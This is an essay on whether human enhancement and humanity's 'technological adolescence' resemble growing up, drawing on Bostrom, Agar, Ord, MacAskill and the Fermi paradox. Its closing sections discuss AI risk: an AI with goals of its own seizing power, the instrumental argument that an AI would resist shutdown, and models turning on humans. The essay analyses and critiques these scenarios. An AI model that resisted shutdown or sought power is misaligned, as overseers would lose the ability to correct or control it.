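Another objection is that every kind of living thing has its own way to flourish. A clover wouldn't benefit from turning into a rhododendron, so there seems to be no reason a human would benefit from turning into something else. Bostrom answers that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about. He also doubts that humans have a fixed purpose that becoming posthuman would defeat. If our purpose is to spread our genes, as evolution might suggest, it has little to do with what is good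 for us. If it is to use our reason, as Aristotle thought, a posthuman could do that even better.

These are good answers to the claim that becoming posthuman must be bad for us, but they don't show that a real enhancement would meet Bostrom's conditions.

### Agar's case for stopping at adulthood

Agar argues in his book *Truly Human Enhancement* that moderate enhancement is fine but radical enhancement, which raises important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans, is imprudent. He thinks radical enhancement might destroy our identities, and that we would be wise not to take the risk.

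Agar's argument starts with memory, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in an article for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies. The brain keeps only an outline of the past and fills in the rest from our present knowledge and interests. If those changed enough, we might no longer be able to remember our old lives properly, or no longer want to. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, but a vastly stronger future Danaher might find the ride too trivial to remember. Agar's own example comes from Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, in which a woman from a world like sixteenth-century Europe gains extraordinary powers and gradually stops caring about who she used to be.

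Most adults don't care much about their old toys either, so Agar needs to show why growing up is different. Danaher sets out Agar's two reasons in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. First, radical enhancement would be a sharper break. Children acquire skills slowly, through practice, while an implant might replace the parts of the brain that do mathematics. Second, adulthood has a special role in life. Agar defines it as the stage at which a person can make final decisions about how to live, with no higher authority on their own basic values. Childhood prepares people for that stage, which is why responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good the child's reasons sound.

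On this view, adults who expected to become posthuman would in effect be children again. They would have to treat their plans as provisional, in case a wiser future self rejected them, and they would have no posthuman parents to guide them. If each new stage led to a still higher one, they would never reach an age at which their decisions were final.

Danaher objects that Agar comes close to winning the argument by definition, since nobody could want to move on from a stage defined as final. He also asks why the change couldn't be gradual, and suggests that the first people to become posthuman could guide the rest. (This wouldn't help the first people, and the rest would need some way to tell which guides to trust.) Finally, he says that Agar compares becoming posthuman with a settled and happy adulthood, when the real alternative might be death.

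Agar (2014) answered him the same month in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, pointing out that dementia is still terrible when it comes on gradually, so going slowly doesn't make a bad change acceptable. He thinks becoming a posthuman or a chimpanzee would be wrong for someone with his values, though he doesn't think there is anything inferior about being either. People love their spouses and the novels of Jane Austen as human beings, and they needn't accept a future self's judgment that these loves were worthless. As for death, he agrees that it can make sense to take a great risk to escape a greater one, as when you jump from a car that is heading for a cliff. But he would still rather survive with moderate enhancements, and he says that this argument gives no reason to reject a radically longer life.

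The comparison with dementia is only half right, since dementia takes abilities away and enhancement adds them. Agar fears losing what he loves, and growing up offers mild reassurance about this. Children usually lose interest in their toys but not in their parents or siblings, which suggests that a mind can grow a great deal without losing its deepest attachments. But adults remain the same sort of creature as their families, while a posthuman might find human company as limited as we find a toddler's. Agar's objection therefore shows that a difference "only in degree" could be big enough to end the relationships that make a change worth having, though it doesn't show that the change would be bad.

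In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) tries to avoid the problem by proposing moderate steps over many generations, with each generation starting a little above the last. Nobody would go through a shattering change, but Brennan accepts that the people who want one are unlikely to live to benefit. This may be a sensible policy, but it is not much like growing up, because no single person goes from human to posthuman.

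### Replacing the brain

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and some hope to replace their brains with electronics or copy their minds onto computers. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) argues that their reasons for wanting this contradict their reasons for thinking it possible.

They want it because they would like to escape death and enjoy a better life themselves. That wish makes most sense if personal identity is a deep fact with no in-between cases, so that the person who wakes up afterwards either is you or isn't. But they think it is possible because they believe a person is a pattern of memories and character, which a computer could carry on. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if we are only patterns, our own survival doesn't matter in the way we suppose.

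One of his reasons concerns partial cases. Suppose surgeons replace half your brain with silicon circuits. If you are a pattern, whether the person who wakes up is you depends on how much of the pattern we decide to require. That decision is partly arbitrary, so nothing very important can depend on it. Another reason concerns copies. If one computer ran your pattern, it would be you. If two did, they couldn't both be you, because they are distinct from each other, and neither would have a better claim to be you. So you would live if only one copy succeeded and die if both did, which seems absurd.

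Transhumanists could reply that if we turn out to be patterns, we should start to value patterns. Weir compares this to someone who treasures amethyst, believing it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. That person can reasonably treasure it less. Transhumanists could instead keep the deeper view of identity and replace the brain bit by bit. Chalmers has argued that you would survive having 1 per cent of your brain replaced with silicon circuits that did the same job, and therefore the next 1 per cent, and so on until none of the original was left. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not all of it. Silicon that works like neurons is obviously more likely to preserve a person than Lego is, but the dispute is over whether doing the same job is enough.

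Growing up also causes trouble for some theories of identity. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, recalls Thomas Reid's example of a schoolboy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and eventually becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, which is impossible. The usual reply is that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. On that view the boy survives as the general, and you might survive as a posthuman who had forgotten you.

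Growing up therefore gives some support for changes that alter a living brain and preserve a continuous chain of memories. It gives much less support for copying a mind onto a computer, since a child keeps the same living brain. Weir's dilemma is about replacing the nervous system, and he leaves open how far it applies to milder changes. Schneider suggests the safest changes would mimic the way a brain changes naturally, though she doubts whether even a memory chip for a law student would qualify.

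According to *Identification with Change* (2023), the philosopher David DeGrazia argues that worries about identity are no objection when people freely choose an enhancement and identify with the result. His view respects people's choices, but it is hard to identify with a result you can't imagine.

### Can a child know what adulthood is like?

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed their judgment. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and becoming one may change what you want. So you can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each life and picking the one you would prefer. Paul thinks some ordinary choices, such as having a first child, are like this too.

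Becoming posthuman would be an extreme example of radical change, and Bostrom uses childhood to suggest that it could be good in ways we can't yet understand. A young child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and perhaps we are equally unable to understand emotions that only posthumans could feel. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point by imagining a tribe of *Australopithecus*, apelike relatives of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, science or most of what we find funny.

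The child's ignorance does answer the objection that nobody should enter a state they can't picture, since children can't picture adulthood and should still grow up. But if we can't picture what we would gain from a change, we also can't picture what we would suffer. A young child understands heartbreak no better than love, and an *Australopithecus* could not have foreseen nuclear weapons.

Children are also much better placed to judge the change ahead of them than we are. They can't imagine adulthood from the inside, but they live with adults, can see roughly how adults' lives go, and can ask people who remember being children. Billions of people have already made the change, most of them without disaster. The first person to become posthuman would have no such evidence. Children also don't have to decide whether to grow up, so it matters little that they couldn't decide well. The comparison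 is therefore a reason to keep an open mind about a change we can't imagine, but not to be confident that it would be good.

### Why growing up usually works

Yudkowsky has argued that growing beyond adulthood would be hard for a reason that the comparison with childhood tends to obscure. Evolution adapted each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one part puts all the others in conditions they never evolved for.

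He illustrates this with Williams syndrome, which is caused by the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome tend to be extremely sociable, and as children they tend to lack the normal fear of strangers. They often speak fluently but have great trouble with arithmetic and shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the back of the brain is smaller than usual while the front is not, so signals from the front too often override those from the back. If so, a relatively larger frontal cortex can unbalance a mind, even though it sounds like an upgrade because it helped to make us human. Schizophrenia and other forms of psychosis are also a warning, since subtle changes in brain chemistry may be enough to cause them.

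A child's brain changes far more than most proposed enhancements would change an adult's, usually without harm. But it follows a programme that evolved through trial and error in countless earlier children, in which the parts grow and adjust together. No such programme exists for enhancing an adult brain. Each enhancement might work by itself and still leave the brain less able to cope with the next one. Growing up is therefore not a good analogy for enhancement, because what makes a child's changes go well is missing in the adult's case.

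This is a strong objection to the third premise, though it can be overstated. Brains are adaptable, and people often recover surprisingly well from injuries that evolution did not prepare them for in any detail. Some of the limits on evolution also no longer apply. Bostrom and Ord note that food is now plentiful enough to support a brain that uses more energy, and that caesarean births allow for larger heads. Yudkowsky himself favours enhancement. He thinks a superintelligent AI might understand the brain well enough to change many parts at once and keep them in balance, which would replace the missing programme. In that case, people could grow up further only after someone had built a superintelligence that could be trusted to operate on them.

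### The pill that keeps you ten

Suppose a pill would keep a happy ten-year-old mentally and physically ten for life. She would stay happy and live as long as anyone else. Should her parents give her the pill?

Nearly everyone would say no, but some of the reasons depend on the details. Her friends would leave her behind, and her parents would die, leaving no one to look after her. So suppose that her friends all take the pill too, and that she will always have kind and competent guardians. She may also want to grow up, and the pill would frustrate that wish. So suppose instead that she has heard all about adulthood, finds it dull, and begs for the pill.

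If you still refuse, as I suspect most people would, you must think adult life contains things worth having, such as deep understanding, romantic love or control over one's own future, and that missing them is a loss even for someone who would never notice. You can't also think that contentment is all there is to a good life, since she would be contented, or that a person's present wishes settle what is good for her.

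This largely supports Bostrom's conclusion. If a contented child can miss out on great goods without knowing it, so can a contented adult. Bostrom adds that if people normally became posthuman, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune, just as we now do when a child fails to develop adult abilities.

But you can refuse the pill and still decline to become posthuman. You could say that what matters is reaching the point where you can understand your own life and take charge of it. The pill would stop a ten-year-old from reaching that point, while an ordinary adult who stays human has already reached it. This is close to Agar's position. He says that children could escape the authority of their future adult selves by resolving not to grow up, which seems to favour the girl who begs for the pill. But he also holds that authority over one's life comes from rational capacities, and a ten-year-old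 doesn't yet have enough of them to make that decision permanently.

The threshold view explains why stopping at ten is worse than stopping at forty. It doesn't show that growth past the threshold is worthless, and we don't usually treat it that way. People who can already run their own lives still study, learn instruments and hope to become wiser, and most would be sorry to hear that they would never learn anything more. The most plausible view seems to be that growth matters most up to the threshold but still matters after it. On this view, someone past the threshold has a reason to want more growth, but a weaker one than the girl has, and the risk of losing what they already love could easily outweigh it.

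So refusing the pill commits you to thinking that a posthuman life could contain great goods you are now missing, but not to taking a different pill that might provide them.

### When the world changes and people don't

All of this concerns a person who goes through the change and is still there afterwards. A singularity might not involve anyone like that. Machines could become vastly more intelligent and transform the world while people kept the same brains, lifespans and feelings. If the machines replaced people altogether, nobody who had hoped to benefit would be left to do so.

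The link to Bostrom's argument is therefore indirect. A superintelligence might discover how to enhance people safely, and people might then choose to become posthuman. A singularity could be good for people now alive in this way, but only if the machines were willing to help and people were free to accept or refuse. Without such help, people living among superintelligent machines would be more like the girl who took the pill, who is still ten years old in a world that others run, than like a child who grows up.

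## Does a civilisation mature the way a child does?

A singularity would happen to the whole world, so many writers compare growing up with the history of humanity rather than with one person's life. They say our civilisation is in a technological adolescence, when its power has grown faster than its judgement. This is a warning, but also mildly reassuring, because most people now get through adolescence. Whether humanity can expect to get through it too depends on why teenagers usually do.

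### How humanity became a teenager

Carl Sagan did much to popularise the idea. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science and soon gaining the power to save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive a "time of perils", while others perish. He had made a similar point in a commentary for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*, transcribed on the web page *Our Technological Adolescence*. The rocket, nuclear and computer technology that sends spacecraft past the farthest planet could also destroy global civilisation, and the world still had some 50,000 nuclear weapons. For Sagan, the comparison meant that humanity had to choose, and as the Cold War ended he thought it had perhaps begun to choose life.

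*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours has existed for about 200,000, which is equivalent to sixteen years of an eighty-year life.

Other assumptions give different ages. *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million years, and on that scale we are eight. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *The Case for Longtermism*, dates our species to about 300,000 years ago, which would make us twenty-four on Ord's original scale. MacAskill himself counts lives rather than years, which makes us a few months old. None of these numbers measures judgement, and Ord's main argument doesn't depend on them.

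That argument is about risk. Ord estimates that humanity had about a one in a hundred chance of extinction or permanent collapse in the twentieth century, and puts the risk of existential catastrophe in this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six, humanity would have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting five centuries and a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten. A period this dangerous has to be short, because either people reduce the risk or it destroys them. This is a much better reason to call the present a stage than any resemblance to a teenager, though it doesn't show how the stage will end. Ord thinks we will probably survive, because people cause the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them. That is encouraging, but people also know that they cause wars, and this knowledge has not been enough to prevent wars.

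MacAskill draws a slightly different lesson in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). As a teenager in Glasgow he climbed buildings, and he once put his foot through a skylight and narrowly escaped serious injury. He now thinks this was foolish because, although he probably wouldn't have died, the chance of dying was still too high. RNZ's *What we owe to future generations* (2022) reports that he applies the point to humanity, which he thinks is in its adolescence and, like a teenager, is bad at thinking about consequences.

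But teenagers can also spoil their lives without dying, by making bad choices that they can't later undo. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes another metaphor for this from MacAskill's book, in which history is like molten glass. People can blow the glass into many shapes while it is hot, but it becomes much harder to change once it cools. MacAskill is worried about lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

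In his review *The Weight of Forever*, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale objects to this picture of maturity. MacAskill hopes for a "long reflection", a safe period in which people work out what the best society would be. Wolfendale compares it to a gap year before humanity chooses a career and settles down for good. He prefers Kant's idea of adulthood, in which every generation can question the values of the one before. This is a little hard on MacAskill, who also warns against fixing values too early. But Wolfendale is right that a civilisation that could never again revise its values would not be very mature.

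The latest version of this comparison, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is about AI. It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer who hopes to meet aliens says she would ask them how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes we had their answer, and he calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage".

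To explain the danger, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they can do ten things in the time it takes anyone else to do one. He thinks a national security adviser should worry about five classes of risk:

1. **Autonomy.** The geniuses might have goals of their own and be able to impose them on everyone else.
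2. **Misuse for destruction.** They might follow orders, including orders from terrorists.
3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a company might use them to dominate the world.
4. **Economic disruption.** They might compete peacefully but put huge numbers of people out of work, or make a few people so rich that they control governments.
5. **Indirect effects.** They might change the world so quickly that it becomes unstable in ways nobody planned, for example by altering human biology or leaving people without a sense of purpose.

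The second risk shows most clearly how power can grow faster than judgement. Someone able to make and release a plague today probably has years of training, a good career and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill millions. Amodei fears that AI could give the same ability to angry loners, and that sooner or later one of them would use it.

Still, he thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully", though he gives no number. He rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, because real models have turned out to be stranger and more like people than its proponents assume. He also thinks nobody can realistically stop the technology. Calling it a rite of passage is convenient for the head of a company that builds it, since people have to go through a rite of passage and can hope to pass. He could still be right, but the metaphor isn't evidence that he is.

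### What teenagers have and humanity lacks

None of these writers claims that humanity is bound to mature because children do. But calling our situation "adolescence" makes it sound as if it will pass with time, as adolescence usually does for teenagers, whose brains keep developing into their twenties whether or not anyone intervenes.

Humanity's poor judgement has a different cause from a child's. Adults already make most of humanity's important decisions, and the leaders who threatened each other with nuclear weapons during the Cold War were middle-aged or older. They continued less because they were individually childish than because they could not trust one another enough to stop. Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, accepts that humanity is not a coherent agent, but points out that we still talk about the interests of companies and countries, which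 aren't coherent agents either. This is a fair defence of talking about what would be good for humanity, but it doesn't show that humanity will become wiser with age, which companies and countries don't reliably do.

Humanity also lacks the elders who keep a child out of danger, so Ord concludes that it will "have to grow up fast". MacAskill agrees that no outside force will step in. Governments can restrain one another with treaties and inspections, but they have to agree on these limits themselves, whereas adults set a child's limits.

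Humanity also lacks the billions of earlier cases that teenagers can learn from. Many societies have collapsed while people elsewhere carried on. But we know of only one civilisation, our own, that has gained the power to destroy itself completely, and we don't yet know whether it will.

### Could there be a programme anyway?

The futurist John Smart thinks civilisations may have something like a child's inherited pattern of development. He calls his account "evo devo", after evolutionary developmental biology. *Evo Devo Universe?* distinguishes evolutionary processes, which are random and creative and lead to many different results, from developmental processes, which are predictable and robust and lead to much the same result each time. Both are at work in identical twins, who differ in their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains but learn to walk and reach puberty at about the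 same ages.

Smart thinks the universe as a whole may work like this. Most of history would be unpredictable, but planets like ours would tend to go through certain major stages. Some things in nature do develop this way. Evolving Thoughts' *Development of the universe* (2008) gives the example of stars, whose "evolution" is regular and predictable. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart goes much further, saying that postbiological life is inevitable on all Earthlike planets, and that human and technological networks on average become "increasingly good, the longer we survive". In *Humanity Rising*, he also discusses "developmental immunity", which suggests that a developing civilisation could resist shocks as a developing body does. If all of this is right, a singularity might be disruptive but normal and usually safe, much like puberty.

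Human history offers some support for the idea of regular stages. As Ord describes, people invented farming independently in the Middle East, east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and the Americas, so something about human beings and their surroundings must have made farming likely. Intelligent machines may be likely in the same way once a civilisation has computers.

But a stage of development can be likely without being safe. Almost every teenager who learns to drive will be tempted to speed at some point, and the fact that this is common doesn't protect anyone from a crash. Smart's argument also depends on development being robust. A child's development is robust because it has a long evolutionary history behind it, and civilisations have no such history. Even with that history, by common estimates about half of human embryos die before birth.

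Smart has a possible answer in cosmological natural selection, the physicist Lee Smolin's conjecture that universes reproduce through black holes and pass on their physical laws with small changes. If intelligent life somehow helps universes to reproduce, then universes in which it develops reliably might have become common. Nobody has observed a second universe, so this is very speculative. Even if it were true, it wouldn't help us much, because a universe could reproduce successfully even if only one civilisation in a thousand survived, just as an oak tree can even though nearly all of its acorns die.

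### Nisbet and Popper against laws of growth

In *Social Change and History* (1969), the sociologist Robert Nisbet traced the idea that societies grow like living things from the ancient Greeks through Christian thinkers to the social theorists of the nineteenth century. By growth he meant gradual change from within, in a definite direction, towards an end that was present from the start. He argued that nobody has ever seen a society change in this way. When historians look at particular places and times, they find long periods with little change, broken by events such as invasions, migrations and new trade. The metaphor of growth seems to fit only when we consider something as abstract as "civilisation".

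Technological adolescence is a metaphor of this kind, since its subject is all of humanity. Nisbet's objection applies well to the atomic bomb, which people usually treat as the start of our dangerous years. The United States built it in the early 1940s because physicists had discovered nuclear fission just before a world war. If they had discovered it in 1925, the first nuclear powers and their rivalries might have been quite different, even though humanity would have been almost the same age.

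Nisbet probably goes too far, because technology does in some ways grow from within. People need furnaces before they can make steel, and steel before they can build railways. Each generation inherits what the last one knew and adds to it. We have much less reason to think judgement grows this way. Ord sees real moral progress over the past two centuries, including wider recognition of the rights of women, children and minorities, but says it did not come naturally with prosperity. Reformers had to fight for it. A child's strength and judgement both develop as parts of one inherited pattern, while humanity's power can increase for centuries without its judgement keeping up.

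The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general objection to laws of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the history of life, or of human society, is a single process that has happened once, so we have no other cases on which to test a law about it. He compared this to watching one caterpillar. However carefully you watch it, you can't predict that it will turn into a butterfly unless someone has seen other caterpillars do so.

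Popper accepted that history contains trends, but said that a trend is not a law and lasts only while the conditions behind it last. A popular argument for optimism relies on such a trend. Ord quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 why we should expect nothing but deterioration ahead when we see nothing but improvement behind us. Almost two more centuries of progress have supported Macaulay. But for most of that time no one had a weapon that could end civilisation, so the record is little evidence of how progress goes when someone does. Ord himself makes the more careful claim that progress will probably continue if we avoid catastrophe.

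Popper also argued that we can't predict the course of history scientifically, because it is affected by the growth of knowledge and we can't predict what we have yet to discover. This counts against pessimists as much as against Smart, since it means there can be no known law that civilisations with advanced technology destroy themselves. It still allows conditional forecasts, such as Amodei's claim that the risks are manageable if people act well. But such a claim needs evidence about each risk and each proposed remedy, which comparing humanity to a teenager doesn't provide.

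### Why most children now survive

For most of history, a great many children died in childhood, though people who compare civilisations to children usually assume that the child will grow up. *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) collects figures from hunter-gatherers and historical societies in many parts of the world. Just over a quarter of babies died in their first year, and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Today about 4 per cent of the world's children die before the age of fifteen.

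Children's inherited programme of development has hardly changed in the last three hundred years, so the difference must come from how they live and how others look after them. Researchers disagree about which changes mattered most. The physician Thomas McKeown gave most of the credit to rising living standards, especially better food. *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (Cutler and Miller, 2005) estimated that clean water accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality in major American cities in the early twentieth century, though a later reanalysis by Anderson, Charles and Rees found a much smaller effect. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock and colleagues, 2024) attributes 40 per cent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccines.

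All of these explanations attribute the improvement to care rather than luck, at least if "care" includes good food and clean water as well as medicine. Luck still affected which children lived, but it does not explain a twelvefold fall in child mortality. This suggests that a natural course of development would not be enough to keep a civilisation safe, and that deliberate precautions could make a huge difference.

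The way people learned to take better care of children is less encouraging. In 1854, the physician John Snow compared London households supplied by two water companies and found that people whose water came from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage were far more likely to die of cholera. He could see this because each company supplied thousands of households. Much of medicine has advanced this way, by comparing those who died with those who didn't. Ord points out that existential risks call for foresight instead of trial and error, since they give no second chances. We need to be as careful as modern parents, but we haven't seen any other civilisation die of what might kill ours.

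People can learn something from smaller accidents and from disasters that almost happened. But the near misses also show how much humanity's survival has depended on luck. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American warships dropped depth charges as warning shots near a Soviet submarine, the B-59. Its captain, who had no radio contact and thought war might already have begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's political officer agreed. Ord says that on any of the three other submarines in the group, the agreement of these two officers would have been enough to launch a torpedo. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the whole group, happened to be on board the B-59, so his consent was also needed, and he refused.

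Ord puts the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at between 10 and 50 per cent, though he stresses that such a war might well not have ended humanity. Arkhipov's judgement was admirable, but it was luck that he was on that submarine. The United States and the Soviet Union took the precaution of setting up a direct communications link for their leaders to use in a crisis only the following year, after luck had helped them avoid war.

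### Does the silence of the sky tell us anything?

If we could find other civilisations and see how they had fared, we would have the earlier cases that Popper said we need. So far we have found none. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked over lunch where everybody was. Our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. Even a civilisation with slow spacecraft could probably spread across it in millions of years, yet we see no sign that any has.

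One explanation is that other civilisations don't survive adolescence. In *The Great Filter* (1998), Robin Hanson listed the steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads among the stars. Life has to start, complex cells have to evolve, then large animals, then animals that use tools, and then one of these species has to develop advanced technology and leave its planet. Since nobody seems to have completed them all, at least one step must be extremely unlikely, or several must be quite unlikely. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. The hardest steps may be early ones that we have already passed, but if the hardest step is still ahead, we are very likely to fail it.

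This is why Bostrom, in *Where Are They?* (2008), hoped that we would find no life on Mars. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common in the universe. The early steps would look easier, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us. He added that a filter ahead of us would have to stop almost every civilisation. Asteroids are a poor candidate because some civilisations would avoid them by luck.

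The lack of visible alien civilisations is worrying only to the extent that we expect civilisations to be common. Suppose we could see any civilisation that survived, and you start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that nearly all civilisations destroy themselves. If you were certain that civilisations often arise, an empty sky would mean that nearly all of them destroy themselves. If you thought it equally likely that they hardly ever arise, an empty sky would raise the 10 per cent chance only to about 18 per cent. If you were 90 per cent sure that they hardly ever arise, it would rise only to 11 per cent.

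So how likely is it that civilisations are rare? People usually approach this with an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

$N$ is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect. $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ the number of habitable planets for each of those stars. The next three terms are the fraction of these planets where life starts, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. $L$ is how many years they stay detectable. People often multiply their best guesses for each term and get a large number of civilisations, so it seems paradoxical that we have detected none.

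Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this method is wrong because it ignores how little we know about some of the terms. In their example, a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, and life around a star depends on nine separate factors, each with a probability of one in ten. Multiplying these gives an average of a hundred stars with life, and there is practically no chance that the galaxy has none. Now suppose we know only that each probability is somewhere between zero and one in five, with every value equally likely. The average is still a hundred, but the chance that the galaxy has no life rises to about 21 per cent. A few cases with a great deal of life keep the average high, while in many others several small factors multiply to almost nothing.

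They then did the same for the real equation, using a range of possible values for each term. The range is widest for how often life begins, since scientists can't rule out that this is common or that it is extraordinarily rare. They concluded that the chance we are alone is between 53 and 99.6 per cent for our galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The higher figures come from giving more weight to our failure to see any large alien civilisation.

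If they are right, the silence needs no special explanation. It is mainly evidence that life or intelligence is rarer than we supposed, and only weak evidence that civilisations die young. Their exact percentages depend on the ranges they chose, and a chemist who was sure life starts easily would be less reassured. But their basic point about averages holds whatever ranges we choose.

It is also hard to explain the silence with AI. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, suggests that AI may help to end most technical civilisations within about 200 years. But a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, could probably still use more energy and materials to pursue its goals after killing them all, and it would be better at building spacecraft than they were.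 An expanding machine civilisation would then replace an expanding biological one, and the sky would be no quieter. To explain the silence, nearly all such machines would also have to die out or stay at home. Some might, but if there were many of them, one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy.

For the same reason, the silence doesn't show that AI is safe. It mostly suggests that few civilisations near us ever got far enough to build it. We also can't use the silence to judge whether Ord's estimate of one in six is too high or too low. If civilisations were common, the sky would be full of them whether five in six survived or only one in a hundred, so a danger can be very likely to kill us and still be much too weak to be the Great Filter.

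Amodei, like Sagan, can imagine the same test happening on thousands of worlds, but for all we know it is happening only on ours. In Sagan's novel *Contact*, people take hope from a radio message because it came from a more advanced civilisation that had clearly not destroyed itself. Such a message would show that survival is possible, but not how likely it is, because civilisations that destroyed themselves would not be sending messages.

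## Does greater intelligence bring better values?

Humanity has no elders to guide it through a singularity, but that would matter less if machines grew wiser as they grew more powerful. Children usually do. A toddler can barely hurt anyone, and by the time people are strong enough to kill, most have learned not to. This is much of the reason the growing-up analogy is reassuring. If machines developed the same way, their judgement would improve rapidly along with their intelligence during an intelligence explosion.

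### Kant, Hume and a very clever machine

Chalmers sets out two views of how intelligence relates to values. On the Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. Hume wrote that someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on their finger is not making a mistake in reasoning. On this view, a machine that wanted only to count grains of sand could become vastly more intelligent, and better at counting, without coming to want anything else.

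On the Kantian view, we can also use reason to work out what to aim at. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't consistently want everyone to act as he does. Kant thought that anyone who reasoned well enough would see that the promise was wrong, whatever they happened to want. If he was right, a superintelligence should be more moral than we are.

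The evidence from humans mostly favours Hume. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and nearly all of them scored well above average. A Kantian can answer that such tests don't measure moral reasoning. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, however, studied professors of ethics, who do reason about morality for a living. The ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating the meat of mammals is wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten some at their last evening meal. A machine might have a stronger will than the professors, but Kant's argument doesn't guarantee it.

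Even a perfectly moral machine might not be good for people alive today. If it judged impartially, it might put a trillion happy machines ahead of us.

### Could a genius have a stupid goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake. His usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach goals. Even if Kant is right and the paperclip maker isn't fully rational, it could still outwit us.

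The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think there is a problem with this definition. A machine that can outthink humans at everything should also be able to reflect on its goals, as people do when they wonder whether their careers are worth the effort. A machine that never questions its goal of making paperclips seems to have a narrower kind of intelligence. They argue that the case for an AI catastrophe uses the broad kind to explain the machine's power, but the narrow kind to explain why it would keep such a trivial goal.

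They are right that a superintelligence could ask whether paperclips matter. But it would have to answer by some standard, and by its present standard any change of goal that led to fewer paperclips would be a mistake. So I think the thesis survives, but only as a claim about which minds are possible, not which are likely. For all anyone knows, a human being could also want nothing but paperclips, yet parents don't worry about that. How likely machines are to have such goals depends on how people make them.

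### Why many goals might lead to power

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro have argued that very different goals give a machine reasons to do some of the same things. Whether the goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, the machine will do better if it stays switched on, stops others from changing its goal, and has plenty of money and computers. It would therefore seek power as a means to its goal, without valuing power for its own sake.

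Alexander Turner and colleagues have expressed this idea mathematically. In a much simplified version of their argument, a machine can accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or resist, which lets it choose among 99 others. If its preferences among the 100 outcomes are random, there is a 99% chance that its favourite is one it can reach only by resisting. Resisting is therefore the better option for nearly all the goals it might have.

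The weak point is the assumption that a machine's goals are random, since developers shape those goals through training. If they train the machine to accept shutdown, even imperfectly, its preferences are no longer random about the outcome that matters most here, and the figure of 99 in 100 no longer applies. The calculation also assumes that the machine ranks final outcomes and pursues the best one, but an agent that cares about obeying the law might refuse to resist shutdown whatever it stood to gain.

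Amodei doubts, for a related reason, that AI will inevitably seek power. He says the argument that it will rests on hidden assumptions, above all that a model pursues a single narrow goal with total consistency, whereas real models pick up many different human motives from the text they learn from. He doesn't conclude that they are safe, but the dangers he describes resemble human fanaticism more than the single-minded pursuit of a goal such as making paperclips. A model that has read many stories about rebellious machines might rebel, or it might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals.

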